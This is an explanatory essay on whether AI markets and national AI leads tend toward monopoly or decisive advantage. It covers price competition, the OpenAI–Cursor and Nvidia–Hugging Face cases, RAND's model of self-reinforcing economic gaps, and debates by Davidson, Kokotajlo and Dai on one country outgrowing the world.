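Prices for a given quality of output have fallen fast. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent within 20 months of releasing GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra report that the leading labs were barely covering their running costs. They compare this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer.

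At that price no firm recovers the cost of training. In the earlier example, a firm that charges $1 for 100,000 tokens and spends $1 to produce them loses the whole $130 million, however many it sells. Investors have to cover the loss until prices rise or some firms give up. Very low prices may be a sign that the market has more firms than it can sustain, as they were in the platform price wars.

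Prices can also fall while market power grows. If a monopolist's full cost per sale drops from $10 to $1 and it lowers its price from $12 to $6, customers pay half as much, but its profit on each sale rises from $2 to $5. Judging competition therefore requires comparing prices with the full cost of training and running the models, and checking whether new firms enter when the margin widens. Anthropic's price rise in spring 2026 does not prove monopoly, because the company had more demand than it could serve.

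### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets developers choose among models from several companies. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy it for $60 billion, to get a coding product that could compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new ones before then.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) accuses Twitter of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and says Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI could cancel the Cursor contract only within a limited time after Cursor changed owners, so it could not wait long to see how SpaceX behaved. It also said it had a new level of responsibility for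 how customers used Astra, its next, more capable model.

OpenAI also stood to gain from Cursor's trouble because its own product, Codex, competes with Cursor. The market research firm IDC made this point in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), which describes the decision as turning access to models into a competitive tool. The two explanations can both be true, since a supplier may sincerely distrust a customer that has broken its terms and also welcome the harm to that customer's product.

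Cursor was well placed to cope with losing OpenAI's models. Its chief executive said they made up only 5 per cent of its use, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, and Anthropic promised more compute for running Claude in Cursor. Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. Developers with their own OpenAI accounts could also have kept using some of OpenAI's models through Cursor.

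OpenAI did not cut off access when the deadline came but extended it, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement to keep its models in the product, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build. Developers using Grok Build would also get Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the deal includes stronger protections over how SpaceX may use the models and their output, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

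The new protections fit OpenAI's stated reason for the cutoff, but the reversal may also have had commercial reasons. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing, and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data-centre capacity as it did to Anthropic. Neither OpenAI nor SpaceX has confirmed this.

The case is weak evidence that model developers can shut out their rivals, since OpenAI tried to leave and then came back. But SpaceX had its own models, plenty of money and a willing alternative supplier. A small company that had built its product around OpenAI's models would have had 11 weeks to rebuild it and little to bargain with.

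### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts open AI models, the data used to train them and the tests used to compare them. More than 18 million people use the site, and they have shared over 3 million models on it. In September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia said it would strengthen the platform's infrastructure and widen access to AI. It promised that developers could keep choosing their own models, cloud providers and chips, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's.

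Nvidia has a commercial reason to want open models to flourish even if it treats every chip maker equally. People who download these models usually run them on Nvidia's processors (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia's largest customers are designing their own chips, so it would benefit from having millions of smaller buyers to replace them.

Critics worry that Nvidia could favour its own chips in subtler ways than banning others. Fortune (2026) points out that developers may design their models for Nvidia's hardware if that becomes the easiest way to release them on Hugging Face. Nvidia would also learn early which models and data were becoming popular, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). Its competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm had all invested in Hugging Face, so a platform partly owned by several chip makers would pass to the strongest of them.

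Network effects matter much more for Hugging Face than for chatbots. Developers publish there because the users are there, and the users come for the models. Anyone can copy an open-weight model to another site, but it is much harder to get 18 million people to move with it. Michael Monaghan, an investor quoted by Axios, argues that developers stay because the site is neutral. This gives Nvidia a reason not to favour its own chips openly, but it might be able to give them a small advantage in speed or convenience without driving anyone away.

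As part of an investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden, the US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let the company "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that officials have also explored whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and another type of processor. If so, that would be a more direct conversion of power in one market into sales in another than anything yet alleged about Hugging Face. An investigation does not show that Nvidia did anything wrong, and it may not lead to a lawsuit. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so its promises about openness had not faced a real test by December 2026.

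### What would show that the market was tipping

Long leads by one company would be stronger evidence of a move towards monopoly than long leads by one model. The size of the lead also matters. If the best open-weight models fell from four months behind the top labs to a year and then two, customers would lose their cheapest alternative, even if first place kept changing among those labs.

Companies leaving the market would be another sign of a move towards monopoly, especially if labs with good models stopped training new ones because they could not afford to. Some may already have left for this reason. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid $650 million for a licence, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs played an important part in all three. Departures would matter less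 if new companies kept entering the market, as xAI did in 2023.

The most direct test of monopoly is whether a leader can raise prices or worsen its terms when compute is plentiful and still keep its customers. A leader might also stop selling its best model and use it only for its own products and research. Its customers would then have to use a worse one, and the size of its lead might not show in its sales figures.

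The chip market could move towards monopoly even if the model market does not. The signs would be that large customers abandon their own chip designs, or that Nvidia succeeds in making supply depend on what else a customer buys.

No single sign would settle whether the AI market is tipping towards monopoly. OpenAI's position at the end of 2023 could easily have been mistaken for tipping, but its rivals had nearly caught up with its models within a year.

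## When a national lead in AI reinforces itself

A country can pull ahead of its rivals economically even if they soon match its best models, by using AI in more offices and factories or building more data centres to run it. Tobias Sytsma, the economist who built RAND's model of decisive economic advantage, found that such a lead can keep growing even without an intelligence explosion. But in his simulations the gap rarely became extreme without one, so the chance of an extreme gap depends heavily on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research.

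### The gaps between a leader and a follower

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. Sytsma tracks the gaps between them in technology (how productive each side's AI and methods are), deployment (how much work AI does across the economy), hardware (the capacity to run AI) and income per head. He measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two sides are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

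Suppose the leader's technology makes every unit of labour, human or artificial, twice as productive, and its AI gives it three times as much labour per person. Its income will be six times the follower's once it has added enough buildings and machines to match. When Sytsma runs the model with fast investment, the income gap is sixfold immediately, while with slow investment it starts at about 3.5 times and rises towards six.

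If x, z, h and y are the gaps in technology, deployment, hardware and income, the three equations of motion are:

rate of change of x = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

rate of change of z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

rate of change of h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
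| λx | How fast a technology gap shrinks (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology improves through using AI widely | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
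| μ | How much extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The head start lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. If φ is 0.5 and nothing else affects the gap, the leader's technology is 65 per cent better than the follower's after a year. With a λx of −0.14, imitation and the follower's own research would close half of the gap in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap widens on its own, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion.

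The term min(z, h) is there because the leader learns only from AI it has the hardware to run. If the leader wants to deploy more than it can run, the τ term pulls deployment back towards what the hardware allows.

### Growth without an intelligence explosion

A negative λ term means that a gap would shrink on its own. Even when all three terms are negative, a lead grows if the gaps widen one another faster than they would shrink on their own. RAND describes one way this can happen when hardware is plentiful and another when it is scarce.

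In the case that Sytsma calls a "stable gap", every λ is −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. If the technology gap is 1 and hardware is plentiful, better technology adds 0.4 a year to the deployment gap. The deployment gap also shrinks by 15 per cent a year, so it settles at about 2.67, where the yearly loss is also 0.4. A deployment gap of that size adds 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53 a year to the technology gap, while imitation removes only 0.15, so the lead grows.

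In general, the deployment gap settles at ρ/|λz| times the technology gap. It then adds βρ/|λz| to the technology gap for every |λx| that imitation removes, so the lead grows if

βρ > λx·λz

Both λ terms are negative, so their product is positive. The full calculation gives the same condition as the shortcut of letting deployment settle first. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel, in which wide use of AI generates data and experience that improve the technology, and better technology is used more widely. In the stable-gap case, βρ is 0.08 and λx·λz is 0.0225.

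If hardware is scarce, the leader cannot deploy all the AI it wants, and the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap. Hardware depends on income. In the same case, with fast investment, a technology gap of 1 and a hardware gap of h give an income gap of 1 + h. This adds 0.05 × (1 + h) a year to the hardware gap, which loses 0.15h, so h settles at 0.5. It then adds only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 a year to the technology gap, less than the 0.15 that imitation removes. The lead shrinks. The general condition for growth is

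βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

and here the two sides are 0.01 and 0.015. Only the hardware shortage holds this leader back. Even so, the gap shrinks by just 2 per cent a year and would take about 30 years to halve, which is why it looks stable in a 20-year simulation.

Sytsma's flywheel case assumes faster imitation, with every λ at −0.2, but sets β and ρ at 0.9 and μ at 0.1. The comparison is 0.81 against 0.04 with plentiful hardware and 0.09 against 0.02 with scarce hardware, so the lead grows in both situations. The logarithmic gap grows by about 70 per cent a year when hardware is plentiful and 15 per cent when it is scarce. At 15 per cent, the gap doubles in under five years, so a twofold lead would become fourfold after one doubling and sixteenfold after the next.

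A hardware shortage can protect a leader as well as limit it. Both sides need more data centres, but the richer side can build them faster, learn more from running them and become richer still. Slow investment in ordinary buildings and machines delays the income gap. But when hardware is plentiful, slow investment cannot stop a lead from growing once it has passed the threshold at which it reinforces itself.

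The evidence for these loops is much weaker than the algebra. Sytsma has no data to estimate β or ρ, so he lets both range from no effect to a very strong one. He bases μ on the share of national output that might go into AI infrastructure, from 0.3 per cent, roughly the recent level, to 10 per cent, comparable to a wartime mobilisation.

### What happened in the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, for 20 simulated years each, picking the uncertain values at random from their ranges. About 20 per cent of the runs converged, meaning the lead tended to disappear. Between 39 and 62 per cent reached a hundredfold income gap, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. To open that gap from parity in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. If the leader then put 10 per cent of its income into hardware,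 it would be spending ten times the follower's annual output.

A longer head start barely changed how many leads kept growing, but it made the growing leads larger. With fast investment, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46 to 62 per cent.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. RAND's summary reports that only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached that gap without one. In 80 of these, the leader was reinvesting its income in scarce hardware, and in the other two the flywheel alone produced the gap. The flywheel tends to run into a hardware shortage as deployment grows, and after that the leader's advantage depends on how much it can build. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one.

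These percentages are easy to misread as probabilities. Sytsma draws λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of his draws have a positive λx, which means they assume an intelligence explosion. In this model, a positive λx always makes the lead grow because the other λ terms cannot offset it. The high share of growing leads is therefore largely a result of the range he chose.

About 2,500 of the runs should have had a positive λx, and roughly 78 per cent of those (1,942) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, about 5 per cent did, and more than half converged. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 10 per cent chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent, rather than the 51 per cent across all the simulations.

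The upper limit for λx is also fragile. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and supposes that automating AI research would make this four times as fast. That would add 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year to the leader's growth rate. He assumes that half of this matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of that half survives imitation, which leaves 0.53. Studies of past AI progress give some support for the first assumption, but the second is a guess. If only a tenth survived imitation, the limit would be 0.21.

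He also seems to use this number incorrectly. He calculates that the technology gap widens by about 0.5 a year, but the equation multiplies λx by the size of the gap, so the gap widens at that speed only when it is 1. When it is 3, it widens by 1.5 a year, three times as fast as the calculation supports. This makes the largest gaps in the simulations look less plausible, though it doesn't affect the conditions for growth without an explosion.

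A growing lead is not necessarily large. In the runs where the lead kept growing without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average about 30 per cent richer than the follower after 20 years. Few people would call that decisive, but these runs meet Sytsma's technical test for a decisive economic advantage.

### How much a late response could achieve

Sytsma then took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and restarted them from the moment when the income gap passed fivefold, this time with the follower responding. In one set of runs, the follower used "full-stack denial", which slows the leader's research and makes it harder for the leader to obtain and build hardware. In another, it used "ecosystem containment", which limits the leader's sales in other countries through measures such as technical standards and government purchasing rules.

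Strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap in 92.8 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 11.5 per cent of those with one. Medium denial prevented it in 67.5 per cent of runs without an explosion and 6.2 per cent of those with one. Where strong denial failed, it delayed the gap by an average of 6.9 years without an explosion and 1.3 years with one.

The flywheel case shows why denial can work. Strong denial cuts β and μ by 30 per cent and makes imitation slightly faster. When hardware is scarce, these changes shift the comparison from 0.09 against 0.02 to about 0.044 against 0.042, so the gap still grows, but by less than 1 per cent a year. Containment does much worse. Even its strong version prevents only 19.3 per cent of the hundredfold gaps without an explosion and 0.8 per cent of those with one. Containment acts mainly on ρ and λz, neither of which appears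 in the condition for scarce hardware.

Denial fails against an intelligence explosion partly because of how Sytsma modeled the policy. The strong version lowers λx by 0.06, while the explosion runs have values of up to 0.50, so in most of them the technology gap still reinforces itself. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would do far better, but the model does not address whether any real policy could do that.

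RAND concludes that weak action taken early works better than strong action taken late. That conclusion is reasonable for explosions, where strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began early enough and much less often if it began later. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked almost equally well across the earlier starting points. Those results also come from only about 80 runs.

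It is also hard in practice for the follower to impose these measures on an economy with five times its income. Export controls on advanced chips currently work mostly in the other direction, with the United States restricting China. A follower could deny the leader much only if it or a friendly country controlled something the leader could not easily replace.

### Labour, catching up and other countries

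Sytsma assumes that AI can do any work a person can, so human labour never limits production. This makes it easier for a lead in AI to become a lead in income. In an appendix, he relaxes the assumption and finds that the effect of adding AI depends on how much of the work AI already does. If AI and people contribute equally to effective labour, 10 per cent more AI increases that labour by only about 5 per cent. As AI takes over more of the work, the increase approaches 10 per cent. Sytsma does not think this rules out a decisive economic advantage, but it could take longer to appear if people remain necessary for important jobs.

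The assumption that catch-up rates are constant matters more for the size of the gap. A follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to copy it. Suppose the gap is measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's. If self-improvement adds 0.10 to the gap each year and imitation removes 5 per cent of it, the gap settles at 2, which means the leader's technology stays about 7.4 times as good as the follower's. RAND acknowledges that stronger catch-up at larger gaps would turn endless divergence into a very large but finite lead. A sevenfold lead might still be enough to dominate a rival, but showing this would take a separate argument.

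Catching up could also become harder if the leader keeps its methods secret or a poor follower loses its best engineers to the leader. Assuming constant rates would then overstate the follower's prospects.

Because the model has only two economies, it leaves out alliances and trade. A follower could share research and data centres with allies, or buy chips from a third country that wanted to prevent the leader from dominating. It could also buy AI services from the leader, which would raise its income but might weaken its reasons to develop its own AI. Allies can help the leader too, so leaving them out does not bias the result in an obvious direction. Tom Davidson's related argument, that one country might outgrow the whole world, has to account for such help from third parties.

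### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The sign of λx depends on whether better AI makes further improvement faster and on how quickly the follower catches up through imitation. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough as AI improves, the leader will improve more slowly than a follower with the same staff and computing power, and the gap will narrow even without imitation.

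*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt so far to measure the first of these. (The lead author, Tom Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI models, had no part in the study of killer acquisitions.) The paper examines when progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, because automated researchers could still face diminishing returns.

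Gaining one point on Epoch AI's capability index with the same computing power takes algorithms that are roughly 15 per cent more efficient. In recent years, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled annually, which suggests that effort must grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. A model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 per cent, or the next point will take longer than the last.

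The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit to programmers from using AI. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that it was moving in that direction.

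This conclusion could easily change with better data. The paper uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but it also cites an estimate of ten times. With the higher estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point, and the engineers' 9 per cent would exceed it. But the engineers probably overestimated their gains. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 per cent a point. If the benefit of each point is rising, though, the average over 16 points understates the benefit of the latest one.

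An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal computing power, and AI learns to improve only one. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency could double and then stop rising until someone improved the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of this kind. Researchers may also run short of computing power for experiments, however many AI assistants they have.

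Faster progress in one kind of work also might not spread to the rest of the economy. AI improves most easily at tasks where it can check its own answers, such as programming and mathematics, so it could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at running a hospital or managing a building site. RAND's technology gap covers the whole economy, so faster progress in AI research alone might not make λx positive.

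Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to company figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems judge AI-generated work.

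The rising share of Anthropic's code written by Claude shows how much of the work AI does, but not how fast that work leads to better models. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that people still had to review that code, and that review became the bottleneck. If writing code takes half of a project's time and reviewing it takes the other half, writing the code instantly would only double the project's speed.

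Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained twofold acceleration. This is evidence against a large jump in the pace of progress, but it can't settle the sign of λx, because a much smaller acceleration could reinforce itself and a doubling could happen once without leading to any further acceleration. Outsiders also have reason to be careful with a company's own assessments. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found it inadequately supported. METR thought the report's staff survey was weak evidence and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

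The evidence that followers can catch up is better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from a leaderboard based on users' votes. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, while the best models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. With these scores, users would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58 per cent of the time. So small a difference would be hard to explain if λx had been strongly positive for several years.

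However, the scores reflect what users like in an answer, and a model that is only slightly better at conversation could be much more useful for research. The leaderboard also doesn't measure deployment or hardware, where a national lead could grow while the models stayed close. And an explosion might be hard to see at first. If the 54-point gap between Anthropic and Alibaba grew by 10 per cent a year, the rate at which technology feeds its own growth in RAND's explosion case, it would be 59 points after a year, and the timing of a single release could easily hide that change.

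## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

RAND's model has only a leader and a follower, so it can't show whether a leader could outgrow all other countries put together. Tom Davidson takes up that question in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He thinks a country that came to produce nearly all the world's output could have a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it, and calls his conclusions speculative.

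### Why accelerating growth favours the larger economy

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. If one economy is eight times the size of another and both grow by 3 per cent a year, each will be about 19 times its original size after a century, and the first will still be eight times the size of the second.

Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. Today a rich country can manufacture more machines but not more workers. With AGI it could turn output into labour, which would produce more output, and so on. This loop alone might not speed up growth, because doubling all the workers and machines could merely double output. Growth speeds up if the bigger economy also does more research, so that doubling its inputs more than doubles its output.

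Davidson illustrates this kind of growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

where Y0 is an economy's starting size, t is time in years and k is a constant. At every moment the economy's growth rate is k times its current size. If k is 0.01, the economy of size 8 starts out growing at 8 per cent a year and the economy of size 1 at 1 per cent. After ten years their sizes are

larger economy: 8 / (1 − 0.8) = 40

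smaller economy: 1 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.1

The larger economy is now 36 times the size of the smaller one and growing at 40 per cent a year. According to the equation, the larger economy's output would become infinite after 12.5 years, so the equation can only describe growth before it reaches some limit.

The smaller economy follows the same path 87.5 years behind, since that is how long it would take to reach size 8. This delay never changes, but the larger economy grows more and more within it. In Davidson's milder example, the leader starts out only 50 per cent larger, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3 per cent growth. If both economies eventually double every two years, the leader is then seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

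Growth that fast would have no precedent. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, calls growth "explosive" if it is about ten times the usual rate in today's leading economies, or roughly 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the leader's economy would grow about 39-fold over a 14-year lead. The review also considers reasons for doubt, including tasks that are hard to automate and hold back the rest, customers who prefer human work, and regulation. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. If they are right, the first premise of his argument is false.

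### Trade and foreign suppliers

In the equation, each country grows alone, but countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it stopped trading with the other countries and they kept trading among themselves, it would face a bloc three times its size. With sizes of 25 and 75 and a k of 0.001, the United States would grow to 33 in ten years and the bloc to 300, so the American share would fall from 25 to 10 per cent.

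Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He finds it plausible that a lead in AI would take the United States past that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If the United States made a similar gain, with its output growing eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of its output to theirs would rise from 25:75 to 200:75, giving it 73 per cent of the total. The same increase would give China two-thirds.

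The comparison with Britain is weak evidence that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's rise took four centuries, more than half of that time before the Industrial Revolution. A country that raises its share of world output from 1 per cent to 8 per cent also still leaves 92 per cent to others, so Britain's rise is not an example of a country coming to produce more than half of world output.

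A bloc of countries could start closer to half of world output than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 per cent of it. The bloc would lose this majority if either Canada or Australia stayed out. Members might also fear that part of the bloc would later outgrow them.

Even a country with most of the world's output would depend on foreign suppliers. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and without access to them the United States would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson replies that a leading country could withstand the loss of trade. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a United States with 60 per cent of the total would keep that share. If its output then doubled every year, it would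 recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use its ability to leave as leverage to negotiate terms under which it would still outgrow the others.

The reply depends on all countries losing equally. The other countries could keep trading among themselves, so they might lose less. If American output fell from 60 to 20 while theirs fell only from 40 to 25, the United States would lose its majority of world output and its bargaining position. A supplier like ASML could also hold out until a second country had good enough AI, and work with that country instead.

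### Why the leader's technology would spread

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries behind the leader can copy technologies that the leader had to discover, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for long periods in the 20th century. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph of how the model's performance improved with more computing time per answer, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Developers can also train their own models on the output of a model they pay to use, and engineers can take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

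To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. An American company might be able to earn $10 million by selling robots to a German factory. The sale would make both countries richer, but German engineers would also learn how the robots work, which would reduce America's lead. That loss doesn't reduce the company's profit, so it would make the sale. In principle the government could allow such sales only when foreigners also paid for what they learned, but it would have to put a price on that knowledge in a vast number of deals.

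Davidson also expects much of the new production to take place abroad. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and AI is worth more when it can direct them. American AI companies would therefore compete to help manufacturers in Germany, for example, whose factories would produce robots that build more robots there. An AI company with a monopoly might take most of the profit, but the robots would still be in Germany.

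Many Americans would object to making their own country and other democracies poorer just to dominate those democracies. Davidson thinks the effort is more likely if a small group seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI to control the economy, or if the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is unsure whether even an American-led bloc could produce more than 90 per cent of world output.

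A leader's advantage depends on how quickly its technology improves and how long followers take to copy it. If copying takes two years and the leader's technology doubles in productivity every ten years, it stays about 15 per cent more productive than the followers' technology. If it doubles every year, it stays four times as productive, and if it doubles every three months, 256 times as productive. To keep the gap to 15 per cent at that last pace, followers would have to copy everything within 18 days.

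### Whether copying would speed up too

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that copying would be too slow. He considered a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought that a country 30 years ahead of all others in the industrial era could probably have taken over the world. By the same reasoning, a lead of four months to three years might be enough during a soft takeoff, and leads of that length are common in technology.

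Kokotajlo also thought such a lead would be easier to keep. An industrial country had to guard its whole economy for decades, whereas an AI developer could keep its ideas inside one company for a few years. Leaks through spies and employees would not speed up 100-fold along with research. Once AI systems did most of the research, few people would know the important secrets, and a company could probably stop its AI systems from leaking them.

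He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" means decisive strategic advantage) that he had made a mistake in this argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every developer has 10 new ideas a year, a leader with 30 ideas that nobody else knows is three years ahead. If everyone speeds up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

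Kokotajlo compares the leader and follower to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. The same happens if every developer keeps all its ideas secret. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the gap in time shrinks dramatically, as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century.

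He still thought a short lead could be decisive. He guessed that a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He was responding to Paul Christiano, who had forecast a gradual takeoff. Christiano doubted that a company could gain such an advantage but agreed that a major power might get far enough ahead to win a war easily.

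In a further reply to Kokotajlo's point about speed, Davidson argues that if AI makes invention 100 times as fast, it should do the same for copying, because someone who copies a product starts with more clues than its inventor had. He also thinks companies spread more technology by selling and publishing than spies do by stealing. If so, better secrecy would stop only a small part of that spread.

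This reply works only if the followers have good AI too. If German companies can buy American AI, or Chinese AI that is slightly worse, they can copy the leader's products at close to the leader's pace. But if the leader has far better AI and won't let others use it to copy them, German engineers may need months to understand a machine that is obsolete by the time they finish. The best open-weight models are only four months behind the best models overall, which suggests followers would have good AI. But that lag arose while the leading labs were selling access to most of their best models, and it could grow if they stopped.

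### Running a whole economy as one organisation

A country could keep its technology at home more easily if its companies did not compete for foreign customers. Wei Dai described one way this could happen in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Large companies have many advantages over small ones, but the work of coordinating people grows faster than their number. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to deal with each other, and 100 people form 4,950. Managers have to monitor employees who are pursuing their own careers, and departments hide their problems from one another.

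Dai argues that a company whose workers were all AI systems loyal to the chief executive would avoid almost all the inefficiency caused by conflicting aims and could grow much larger. He finds it quite plausible that some countries would then nationalise their productive resources and put one AGI in charge of them. Such a country could out-compete countries unwilling to do the same, unless they had some other advantage. It would also have the internal coordination that Davidson thinks the United States lacks.

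Loyal workers would not remove every limit on size. The central system would still have to find out what each factory needed, and a single flaw could stop every factory that ran on copies of it. One planner might also try fewer new ideas than a thousand competing companies would. And if several countries had equally good AI, they could all reorganise in this way. Reorganising would add to the advantage of a country that was already well ahead in AI, or more willing to centralise, but Dai's argument doesn't explain how one country would get ahead in the first place.

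### Adoption at home and Britain's industrial lead

Technology also has to spread within a country, from the laboratory to its offices, farms and factories. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that this spread matters more than who invents something first. Because a technology like electricity has so many uses, the country that adopts it fastest across its whole economy gains the most. On this view, a country with the best AI models could fall behind one that used slightly worse models in many more workplaces. A leading country that kept its AI very secret might also prevent its own factories from using it.

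In an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said his book addresses a narrow question about Britain: if technology drove the country's rise, how did the advances of the First Industrial Revolution make it the leader in productivity? He does not claim to explain everything about the rise of great powers.

Britain is also the best historical test of whether an industrial leader can outgrow everyone else. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, a textbook table, gives these shares of world manufacturing output, in per cent:

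| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

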